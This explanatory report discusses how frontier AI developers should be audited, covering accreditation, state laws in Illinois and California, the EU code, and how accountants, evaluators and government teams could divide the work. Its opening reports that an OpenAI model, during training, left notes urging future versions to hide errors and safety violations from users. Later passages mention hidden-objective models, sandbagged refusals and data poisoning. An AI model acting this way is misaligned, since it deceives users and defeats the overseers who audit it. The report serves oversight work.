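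It matters who made the AI an auditor uses, because the most capable models come from the companies under audit. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began leaving instructions for its future versions, advising them to hide errors and violations of safety requirements from users. If an auditor used a later OpenAI model to search OpenAI's records, that model might miss such a note or act on it. No such case in an audit is publicly known, but an auditor would find it hard to rule out. The company could also see what the auditor was asking its model, or cut off access during the audit.

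An auditor could use a rival's model instead, but that would send one developer's secrets to another. A model with downloadable weights avoids both problems because the auditor can run it on its own secure computer, although it will probably be less capable than the newest commercial models. Whichever model it chooses, the auditor should hide some known faults among the records without telling the developer, and publish the share the model finds.

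## Who would accredit the auditors?

An American accountant needs a state licence to sign an audit opinion, but nobody needs official approval to audit a frontier AI developer. The White House Accord's signatories can therefore hire almost anyone by the end of December. Accreditation could give outsiders a reason to trust an auditor whose work they cannot see. But an accreditor must be able to tell good work from bad, and very few people can do that for audits of frontier models.

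### The chain behind a certificate

An international accreditation system already exists for firms that certify how organisations are run. For example, Schellman certified Anthropic under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. Schellman is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), a nongovernmental American body that checks whether certifiers are competent and impartial. Foreign accreditation bodies in turn check ANAB, under an arrangement set up by the International Accreditation Forum. Bodies that pass recognise each other's accreditations, so a customer in Germany has some reason to trust a certificate from an American firm.

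ANAB's British counterpart is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), the only body the British government recognises for this work. The United States has several accreditation bodies, and a certifier that finds one too strict can apply to another. These bodies all follow the same international rules, which limits how lenient any of them can be.

To accredit a certifier, ANAB or UKAS reads its procedures, checks its staff's qualifications and watches its auditors audit a real client. The accreditor returns at intervals and can suspend or withdraw the accreditation. Watching an audit would be harder at a frontier developer, because the developer would have to let another outsider see its secrets.

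Since July 2025, a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for firms that certify AI management systems. It builds on an older standard for all management-system certifiers, which covers matters such as impartiality and complaints. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier's team must understand AI technology, how organisations develop and run AI systems, and how to assess their risks and effects on people. The standard also has rules on how long an audit should take, which makes it harder for certifiers to win clients by offering shorter audits.

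A team could meet these requirements with good general knowledge of machine learning but little expertise in frontier safety, and without ever having tried to get a dangerous capability out of a model. That is reasonable, because the standard is for people who audit management systems. Accreditation under it is good evidence that a firm can check whether a developer has sensible procedures and follows them, but almost no evidence that the firm can assess alignment. A company director who sees the phrase "accredited AI auditor" could easily miss this distinction.

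Accreditation for testing laboratories would suit model evaluators better. Under its main standard, ISO/IEC 17025, a laboratory that measures lead in drinking water has to show that its methods work, estimate its margin of error and compare its results with other laboratories'. An evaluator could do much of this for tests of hacking ability, but it could not check a new model's result against an exactly known value, as a laboratory can when it tests water prepared with a known amount of lead.

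### Who qualifies in Illinois

Illinois was the first American state to require audits of frontier developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, applies the audit requirement to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. From 2028, each must hire an outside auditor every year to report whether the company has substantially complied with the act's main safety section, which requires it, among other things, to follow its own safety framework.

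The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could apparently meet the experience requirement by having hired such people before. The act sets no minimum for how many it needs or how skilled they must be.

Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The act does not define "financial interest". Owning shares in the developer would clearly count, but it is less clear whether Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would.

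Two founders of an AI assurance company argue in a Chicago Tribune column on the law that many specialist evaluators have research relationships with the developers, and that this is the one arrangement the law forbids. That overstates the ban, which covers financial interests, because a research partnership need not involve any. METR's free use of developers' models might still raise the question of whether it has a financial interest.

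In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to meet the criteria at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, and safety researchers may lack formal audit experience or the independence the act requires. The law firm suggests that developers consider cybersecurity and SOC 2 auditors, who could gain the missing expertise before 2028.

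The act penalizes only the developer, by up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, so an auditor that signs a careless report faces no penalty under it. The state attorney general could perhaps sue a developer that hired an unqualified auditor, arguing that the developer never had the audit the act requires. The attorney general's office would then be judging the auditor's competence after the audit, in a case against the developer.

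The act does give readers some help in judging for themselves. The report must name the people who did the audit, describe their methods and the information they reviewed, and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. The developer must then publish the report within 30 days, though it may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details.

### What California's registry proves

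California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September 2026. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, and SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of compliance with state law, as Ramos reported.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the text of the registry law. From January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must register first. California already requires large frontier developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so an audit of whether OpenAI had followed its framework would probably require registration, though research into whether its models were scheming might not.

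To register, an auditor supplies its contact details, any certifications it holds, a description of up to 500 words and the procedure it follows. It must explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The state then issues a registration number, which the auditor must display in its advertising. The law does not provide for anyone to test the auditor first.

Registration therefore shows that an auditor has filed its paperwork, not that it is competent. The registry must carry a notice that California does not recommend or endorse the auditors on it, but a customer who sees a state registration number in an advertisement may assume that the state endorses the auditor.

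Registration is still useful because the state knows whom to investigate and registered auditors have specific duties. Each audit team must together have the necessary skills, including any specialist expertise. An auditor cannot review controls it helped design, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. It must also tell the client what it could not assess and where it lacked sufficient access. If it breaks these rules, the state can remove it from the registry, which would bar it from this kind of audit.

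An earlier draft of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job with the client only while they are working on the audit, so they could apply the day after it ends.

The state would probably learn of most bad audits through complaints. Anyone can file one, and the law protects an auditor's employees who do. But the auditor gives its report to the client, and AB 1405 does not require either to publish it. Apart from the auditor's own staff, the people who know most about the audit will work for the client, and they are more likely to complain about a harsh audit than a lenient one.

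Licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards instead count as meeting the law's rules on independence and competence. The California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints about them. The board can tell whether an accountant has broken the profession's rules, but it has no obvious way to tell whether a test of an AI model's knowledge of biological weapons was any good.

SB 813 could provide the missing check on competence. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the summer version of the bill would have created a state commission to write standards for AI audits and procedures for suspending auditors. The commission would also have set criteria for designating qualified auditors as "independent verification organizations", a status much closer to proof of competence than a place on the registry. Lawmakers amended the bill in August, so the final law may differ.

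### The EU code's evaluators

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI deals with people who evaluate models, a narrower job than auditing a company. Its signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. Signatories can skip this if the model is similar to or safer than one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find anyone qualified.

A qualified evaluator must know the risk in question, have skill and experience in evaluating models, have suitable security measures, and agree to protect confidential information. Of the three sets of rules, these come closest to describing a group like METR or SecureBio, because they require experience in evaluating models.

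A developer that claims it could not find a qualified evaluator must have made a real effort to find one, such as a public call open for 20 business days. It must also account for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment. This exception is realistic when so few evaluators exist, but a developer could make its search more likely to fail by offering low pay or too little time with the model.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | EU code of practice |
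|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Yearly audit of a developer's compliance with the act | Audits of controls needed to comply with state law | Outside evaluations of models that pose systemic risks |
| Competence | "Demonstrated competence", including experience of hiring experts in frontier safety | The team must have the necessary skills between them | Knowledge of the risk, and experience in evaluating models |
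| Conflicts of interest | No financial interest on either side, and no fee that depends on the result | No interest likely to impair independence, no review of one's own work, and a 12-month wait for some former staff of the client | The evaluator must be independent, but the list of qualifications includes no waiting period |
| Security | The developer sets the rules | No security standard, but auditors must keep records for ten years | Suitable security measures and an agreement on confidentiality |
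| Penalty for a bad auditor | None in the act | Removal from the registry and possible referral to the attorney general | None in the code |

Illinois, California and the EU code don't require auditors to pass a test before they start work. In Illinois and under the EU code, the developer is the first to judge whether its auditor is qualified, and it has the most to gain from a lenient standard. In California, auditors mostly vouch for their own qualifications.

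The Illinois and California rules on records could also conflict. Illinois lets a developer forbid its auditor to copy, keep or remove material, while California requires registered auditors to keep, for at least ten years, the documents that support their conclusions. If one audit had to satisfy both laws, the auditor might have to rely on the developer to store the evidence on its behalf and not lose or alter it.

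### Rules from the evaluators

Evaluators have begun to write their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum, the group behind September's open letter, published AEF-1 as its first standard. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for a credible evaluation, such as enough time with the model, but an evaluator can meet them and still do poor work.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), some of whose staff helped write AEF-1. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" and wants a more ambitious and detailed "gold standard" that would settle practical questions, such as when auditors should see information about a model's training and whether they should use the developer's laptops to view it.

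Evaluators know from experience which restrictions ruin an evaluation, while a committee of accountants or civil servants might not realise that five days is too short for one. But evaluators could also write rules that favour themselves, so it would make sense to let them draft the technical rules and have someone else approve them.

AVERI is a nonprofit think tank that promotes audits of frontier developers and builds auditing tools. Brundage writes that it is not trying to be the auditor "exactly", although it has planned some pilot audits. It can therefore propose strict rules without worrying about losing business if it fails to meet them.

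But AVERI's funders include AIUC, which sells certification for AI agents; Coefficient Giving, whose links to an Anthropic investor have caused trouble for METR; and several current and former employees of frontier developers, none of them executives. Brundage says that no donor provides most of the money. These ties are acceptable for a think tank that publishes its funders' names. If AVERI became an official accreditor, it would at least have to stop taking money from AIUC, whose certification it might have to judge.

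### A board that inspects auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. This nonprofit could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. AVERI adds in its launch post that such a body could pay better than the government does, which would help it hire people who know how to test models.

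Audit firms must register with the PCAOB, much as AI auditors will in California. But the PCAOB also inspects the audit firms' work, every year for firms with more than 100 public-company clients and at least every three years for smaller ones. Inspectors choose particular audits, read the working papers and question the audit team.

A board for AI could do the same. It might pick one of Accenture's assignments at Anthropic and ask how the team knew that a filter had covered all of the company's traffic. If the team had only read a policy document, the inspectors would find out, so inspection is much more valuable than a certificate. The developer would have to let the inspectors see its secrets, as well as the auditors, so the board would need legal powers or a clause in every audit contract.

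Brundage and colleagues separately propose that the evaluation field set up its own accreditation programme, with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialities. This suits auditing, which requires very different skills. SecureBio could earn an endorsement for biological risks without having to show that it can break into a computer network.

### Britain starts with individuals

In September 2025, the British government said it would bring together professional bodies and others to write a voluntary code of ethics for the wider AI assurance industry and a description of the skills practitioners need. These would lead to professional certification or registration of individuals. The government held off on accrediting firms because the standards for judging them were still developing.

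The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors had a similar plan two years earlier. According to Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing* (2023), the association intended to write a code of conduct and training courses, then create a certification programme. Shea Brown, one of its founders, said that people discussing standards tended to forget the auditors, who came from varied backgrounds and needed to become professionals.

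Certifying individuals has an advantage in a field where people change employers so often, because a qualification moves with the person. But the British scheme is for a market of more than 500 firms, most of which have nothing to do with frontier models. OpenAI's board would learn very little about an auditor from an exam that suits someone who checks recruitment software for bias. Even an excellent auditor can do a bad audit if her employer gives her three weeks and depends on the client for half its income.

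### Too early or too late?

Desai and Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN want rules for auditors soon. Desai would include accreditation "where appropriate", as a further check on competence and impartiality. Both their firms sell certification, which gives them a commercial interest in such rules, but they could still be right about what happens without any.

A 2022 German Marshall Fund report warned about "audit-washing", in which a weak audit distracts from a problem or excuses it. Computer Weekly's *AI accountability held back by ‘audit-washing’ practices* explains that technology companies often assessed themselves, and that outside reviewers often judged them against the companies' own goals. A frontier developer could similarly hire a friendly firm to confirm that it had met a modest target.

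Delay would also favor the firms that get the first contracts. The accord's signatories are due to hire auditors a year before Illinois requires its first audits and two years before California's registry opens. When Illinois asks for demonstrated competence in 2028, these firms will be able to cite their work under the accord, and any that did it poorly will still have more experience than their competitors.

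The Chicago Tribune columnists think a profession can develop only after good measurement exists. Their examples include Underwriters Laboratories, which an insurance investigator founded in 1894 to test electrical products, and the Chicago Board of Trade, which sorted grain of uncertain quality into standard grades. They claim this order never varies, but New York began licensing public accountants in 1896, decades before American companies had common accounting rules. Still, their argument fits alignment well, because it would be hard to accredit someone to measure a model's hidden intentions when researchers disagree about how to do it.

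Technology groups that opposed the Illinois law made a related objection, that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without nationally recognised standards. The problem is real and affects accreditors as much as auditors, though some of the groups' members would presumably prefer no audits at all.

Credit rating agencies show what can go wrong when official recognition comes before clear criteria. In 1975 the SEC began to give certain agencies' ratings legal weight without defining which agencies qualified. An agency mainly had to show that the market already recognised it nationally, which was difficult for a newcomer without the SEC's approval. At the start of 2003 only three agencies had this status. They later gave their top ratings to many mortgage securities that failed, so the SEC's recognition had kept out competitors without ensuring quality.

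Early accreditation for AI auditors could have a similar effect. If an accreditor required three years of independently inspected quality controls and a Type 2 security report, Schellman and the Big Four would have little trouble qualifying, but METR, with fewer than 50 staff and only a Type 1 report, might fail. The list of approved auditors would then leave out one of the most experienced evaluators.

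Fees could also shut out small groups. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) cites a state estimate that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors registered and split that cost equally, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. The law caps fees at the cost of running the scheme but doesn't require them to cover all of it, so California could charge small nonprofits much less.

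Accreditation will not make an auditor honest if the client can still choose a different auditor. Gujarat's pollution auditors were all certified, and many still made up readings.

The best compromise would be to accredit auditors provisionally for particular tasks, beginning with those that have clear right answers. An accreditor could soon judge whether a firm knows how to trace releases to test records or test security by trying to steal model weights. For alignment and the overall case about risk, it could approve auditors for a year at a time after reading samples of their work, with the developers' secrets removed. One excellent review could be enough to qualify a young research group, but even a large firm with a good reputation would have to submit its work.

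### Who could examine the examiners?

ANAB and UKAS know how to run an accreditation scheme, but they would need experts on frontier models to judge the technical work. Those experts would come from the same small group as the auditors. If, at a guess, 50 people can lead a review of a developer's risk argument, an accreditor that hired ten of them would take a fifth of the people it is meant to supervise. Part-time reviewers would be cheaper, but they would often be judging friends, former colleagues or competitors.

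Developers employ many of the other people with the right knowledge. Their staff could explain to an accreditor how a model works, but should have no vote on who qualifies, since a developer could use that vote to exclude a strict auditor. UK AISI has the skills and takes no fees from developers, so it would be a good source of examiners, provided it did not also audit the same companies.

An American government accreditor would have to overcome political suspicion of the most experienced evaluators. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that administration officials have been sceptical of the groups best suited to this work because of their ideological leanings. Many safety reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and generally favours slower AI development. Those ties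 had threatened to make outside evaluators unacceptable to Trump. An accreditor that answered to the White House could reject an evaluator such as METR for its views while appearing to apply a technical standard, so it should have to publish its reasons for each refusal and allow appeals.

A practical exam would make accreditation depend less on opinion. The examiners could train a model with a hidden fault, or remove a few test results from a set of company records, and see whether the auditor noticed. In a similar test in 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could not examine the model's weights or training data, failed, so an exam would have to give candidates the access they would get in a real audit.

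The exam would also need many faults. Suppose an accreditor plants five and passes anyone who finds at least four. A mediocre auditor with an even chance of finding each one would pass 19% of the time. With 20 faults and a pass mark of 16, the same auditor would pass less than 1% of the time, while one who finds nine faults in ten would pass about 96% of the time. Training 20 faulty models would be expensive, but examiners could train only a few and plant the other faults in documents and logs, which would cost less.

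UK AISI and university researchers could design the exam, and an existing accreditation body could run it. They would have to replace the faults regularly, because candidates talk to each other and because an auditor who can find last year's hidden objective may miss one in a newer model. Even a good exam would cover only the faults its designers had thought of, so a board would still need to inspect some real audits.

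The PCAOB includes experts without giving them a majority. American law requires exactly two of its five members to be current or former certified public accountants. A board for AI auditors could likewise reserve two seats for experienced evaluators and fill the other three with people who have never worked for a developer or an auditor. The two experts could explain why an audit was weak, but they would have to persuade at least one outsider before the board excused it.

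## Could several kinds of auditor share the work?

No candidate is good at all five of an auditor's tasks, so developers have begun to use several at once. OpenAI has given four organisations separate assignments, and Anthropic expects frontier developers to work with multiple evaluators, according to ITPro. But someone still has to decide who examines what, notice anything nobody has examined, and take responsibility for the overall conclusion.

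### What other industries leave to governments

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) contains the most detailed plan for dividing the work between governments and private auditors. It examines who writes the tests, who collects the evidence and who judges it in nine audit regimes. Eight are American and cover aircraft safety, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, ratings of financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. The ninth is European and covers large online platforms.

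Governments did more of this work where an audit was "critical", meaning that outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risk was uncertain, claims were expensive to verify, or the information was sensitive. They also did more where a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved at every stage. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government only checks the auditors.

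Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into three steps:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. A very critical one needs a public body or an auditor that a public body appoints.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. Private firms become more attractive when there are many audits and little secret information.
3. Match each audit to the kind of auditor whose strengths fit it.

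For AI, they conclude that governments should directly take part in testing models for critical risks, such as threats to national security, especially where testers need to see inside the model. Private auditors under public supervision could audit governance and most aspects of security, and run standard tests that require only the access a user has.

The study describes who audits nine industries but does not measure whether those arrangements work. Its conclusion about AI also depends on how dangerous AI is. The authors scored each industry from 1 to 3 on the conditions that call for public involvement. Accounting averaged 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66, while AI could fall anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. Someone who thinks the risks are modest could use the same method to justify leaving most of the work to private firms.

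The plan would also need far more public auditors. Stein and colleagues think a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU might need hundreds. They scaled staffing in other regulatory regimes to the size of the American AI industry, using a 2024 estimate of $25 billion. This gave 600–900 staff based on aviation and 100–200 based on medical devices. They call these figures rough, but even the lowest is far above the roughly ten technical staff CAISI had in 2025. Until governments can hire more, they could appoint outside specialists for the critical tests, as the plan allows.

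### One firm or several

In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) ask the narrower question of who should check whether a company follows its own framework. They rate six kinds of firm on five criteria. The Big Four score low on AI expertise and high on the other four criteria. Evaluation organisations such as METR have that expertise but no experience of compliance reviews.

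Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest three levels of review. The cheapest uses a Big Four firm alone, a better one adds an evaluation organisation as a subcontractor, and the fullest adds several specialists, for example in cybersecurity. The ratings are their own judgements and are generous to the Big Four, whose reputation rests on financial audits. At least one author is affiliated with METR, which could get some of this work.

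Extra specialists are only worth paying for if the company gives them material that needs their expertise. If it shares only organisation charts and board minutes, an accountant can review them without help from METR.

A developer could hire each firm separately, hire a consortium, or hire one lead firm that subcontracts the rest. Homewood and colleagues warn that separate contracts and consortia can leave employees unsure who is responsible for what. A lead firm avoids some of that confusion, but it must choose its subcontractors carefully. For example, if the developer already pays a testing firm for its biological evaluations, the lead firm should not hire that firm to judge them.

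### How financial auditors use specialists

A financial auditor can bring in specialists, as in an attestation engagement. For example, a company that owes its staff pensions has to estimate how long they will live, so its auditor may hire an actuary to check the estimate. This actuary works for the auditor and is separate from the one who helped the company make the estimate.

Under the international standard, ISA 620, the auditor must consider whether the specialist is competent and objective, and agree with the specialist on the scope of the work. The auditor then checks whether the specialist's assumptions, methods and data make sense. The auditor alone is responsible for the opinion, so a clean report normally cannot mention the specialist, in case readers think they share that responsibility.

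An accounting firm could use a biological evaluator in much the same way. It would have to ask whether the testers had enough time and whether the model's refusals had hidden its capabilities, but it would not need to know virology. An actuary can start from established life expectancy tables, but an evaluator may have had to invent the test, so the firm would need AI experts on its own staff to challenge the evaluator's choices.

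Hiding the specialist's name would be a mistake in an AI audit, because readers may trust SecureBio's view of a virus test more than an accountant's. American auditing rules offer a useful alternative. When another accounting firm has audited part of a company, such as a subsidiary, the lead auditor may divide responsibility with that firm, but must disclose the division in its own report and state how much of the company the other firm covered.

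### Inspectors who stay at the bank

Clubic reports that Anthropic admits its comparison of METR's team to resident bank examiners is imperfect. Large American banks have both outside accountants, who give an opinion on the bank's accounts, and examiners, who judge throughout the year whether the bank is sound. The accountants must agree to show regulators their working papers, so neither group has to start from nothing.

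Bank examiners seem to learn things that outsiders cannot. *Bank Supervision as Information Production* (Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) tried to predict American bank holding companies' confidential ratings from their earlier ratings, finances and market data. The model explained 70–80% of the variation between 2005 and 2023. Ratings differed more from its predictions when examiners had more private information. That suggests inside access changes examiners' conclusions, though it does not show that the conclusions become more accurate.

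In *Send Them In*, Leicht proposes something similar for AI. A few people from an outside organisation would read OpenAI's Slack, sit in its cafeteria, look through logs and ask to talk to executives. He argues that many of the worst risks come from training decisions, which a company may make long before it releases anything. An annual auditor might find the minutes of such a decision, but a resident could hear from the engineers who disagreed with it.

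METR can publish its findings, unlike bank examiners, who keep their ratings confidential. But according to Clubic, METR's embedded team is isolated from its other researchers, even those working with Anthropic on different projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but auditors who share a task need some permitted way to exchange information.

### One claim, three teams

Suppose a developer says that it tested a new model for biological risk before release, that the model stayed below the threshold in the developer's framework, and that the developer protected the weights as promised. Three teams could divide the audit as follows.

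| Part of the claim | Accounting or certification firm | Specialist evaluator | Cleared government team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested before release | Matches dated results and approvals to the released version | Judges whether the tests could have revealed a dangerous ability | No role |
| Below the threshold | Checks that the company reported every test and did not move the threshold afterwards | Repeats the most important tests with safeguards off | Tests the model on problems known only from classified information |
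| Weights protected | Checks access lists and logs, and has penetration testers try to get in | Tests whether the company's own AI agents could reach the weights | Judges the defences against foreign intelligence agencies |

The US government already does some of this work. By September 2025, CAISI had spent more than a year evaluating OpenAI's models in areas including chemistry and biology, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The need for security clearances makes this work harder to organise than financial supervision. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that no examination by FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers, has ever produced information that was a national security asset.

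Suppose the accounting firm compares version numbers and finds that the developer trained the model for four more days after the biological tests. The accountants can prove this but cannot say whether it matters. If one firm leads the audit, it can ask the evaluator to repeat some tests on the released version. Under separate contracts, the accountants might mention the extra training in one report while the evaluator describes the older model in another. Both reports would be correct, but a reader who combined them could wrongly conclude that the released model was safe.

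In this example the accounting firm should lead, because much of the claim concerns records and controls. A named partner signs the overall conclusion and takes responsibility for the firm's own work and for the evaluator's work, which the firm commissioned and checked. The partner cannot take responsibility for classified tests, so the report names the agency that ran them, gives its unclassified result and discloses that the firm relied on it. The evaluator should also sign its own findings, so that the firm cannot quietly soften them.

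If the main claim were that a model had no hidden aims, an evaluator such as METR or Apollo would be a better lead auditor, with accountants checking the records for it. Homewood and colleagues note that Big Four firms occasionally work as subcontractors.

A clean conclusion would not show that the developer had set its threshold at the right level. Homewood and colleagues treat assessing that as a separate "adequacy review". A lead auditor who has not done one should say so next to the signature.

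### Who is responsible for the gaps?

Written accounts of shared AI audits often leave responsibility vague. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of writing about AI audits, found that 65.5% of the documents described several roles sharing the work. The documents usually left implicit who led the audit and who was accountable for the result.

Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole audit, including its scope, conclusions and report. Even if the developer hires its security testers separately, the lead should see their findings and look for gaps between ordinary security and AI-specific dangers. One such danger is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data. A penetration tester may think AI researchers should check for this, while the researchers may assume the security team already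 has.

The lead can find many gaps by listing every claim and every route to the model before work starts, then putting a team's name beside each one. The published report should identify any item that nobody is available to check. Such a list for OpenAI's four assignments would have shown immediately that nobody was checking whether the company kept its own safety commitments.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead auditor could still be a front for a subcontractor who does all the work. They suggest making the lead sign the findings, and cite evidence from financial auditing that signatures improve results. They would also let people who recently left a developer work as subcontractors on narrow technical questions if a long waiting period would otherwise exclude them. This would make some scarce experts available without letting them lead the audit.

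### When the auditors disagree

The evaluator might find the model below the threshold while the government team finds it above. Both could be right, because they ran different tests. They might also have used their judgement differently. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues studied the ratings that professional examiners give American banks in *Noisy Experts?* (2024), and warn that examiners' discretion can introduce costly "noise", or inconsistency between decisions.

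When auditors disagree, the lead should accept the more worrying result until somebody explains the difference, because this is safer than taking an average or a vote. But this rule would produce more false alarms. If each of three teams independently had a 5% chance of wrongly finding a breach, there would be a 14% chance that at least one did. A worrying result should therefore delay the release for a quick retest, and the final report should describe any disagreement that remains.

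Developers may also dispute what auditors are entitled to see. Brundage and colleagues recommend independent mediation so that these disputes do not stall the audit. They would also let auditors draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors can, if a company withholds something without good reason.

### Cost and the gentlest assessor

Several contracts cost more to set up than one, and three teams may ask the same engineers for the same interview. The largest developers can afford the fees, but evaluators' time is scarcer. Stein and colleagues think that collecting evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. A lead firm can reduce duplication by keeping one list of requests and sharing the evidence with every team allowed to see it. Homewood and colleagues also suggest that the company appoint one person to deal with the reviewers. Smaller developers would still find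 a shared audit expensive, because some costs do not fall when the audit covers less.

A developer that hires each auditor separately can also give its most sensitive question to the auditor least likely to expose a problem. That might be a friendly firm, or a good evaluator with too little time or weak publication rights. Even when the developer has no such motive, the public's chance of hearing about a problem depends on which evaluator finds it. SecureBio, for example, needs Anthropic's approval to publish, though it was the natural choice to review biological risk and there is no sign that Anthropic chose it to keep the results quiet.

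Banks have exploited similar choices. In 2007 Countrywide, a large American mortgage lender, changed its bank's charter and moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a regulator that many people considered more lenient. Countrywide was in serious trouble within months, and Congress later abolished the office.

Standard contracts would give every auditor the same basic rights. Stein and colleagues also suggest appointing auditors from a pool according to their expertise. If the developer still chooses the lead auditor, the lead should at least control the other assignments and publish them before work begins. A lead that the developer can easily replace may also make choices that favor the developer, which is another reason for the board to appoint it for several years.

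### What the company's own auditors can add

The White House Accord already requires an internal team to check that a company's controls work. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains how a developer could organise one. Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to its board, so they do not depend on the managers whose work they check. They are also present between outside audits. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, or roughly three a year, so an annual outside audit could easily miss two of them.

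One approach divides the work into three levels: the model, monitoring and access controls, and governance. Findings about the model go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways to defeat its safeguards. Findings about governance last longest. An internal team could check the model's tests at every release and review the board's procedures once a year.

Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team, in which a senior employee runs internal audit and brings in outside specialists. The employee can handle the most sensitive material, while the specialists supply skills the company lacks. Those specialists should not later audit the same work for the public.

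Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance on its own. Financial auditors may still use an internal team's work after considering how competent and objective the team is, but they repeat some of the work and make the most important judgements themselves.

A lead auditor could treat a developer's internal team the same way. A team that kept a list of every route by which people reach a model, and checked each month that the safety filters ran on all of them, might have caught the gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters within weeks instead of eleven months. The outside auditor could then compare the list with the company's network records to see whether the team had missed a route.
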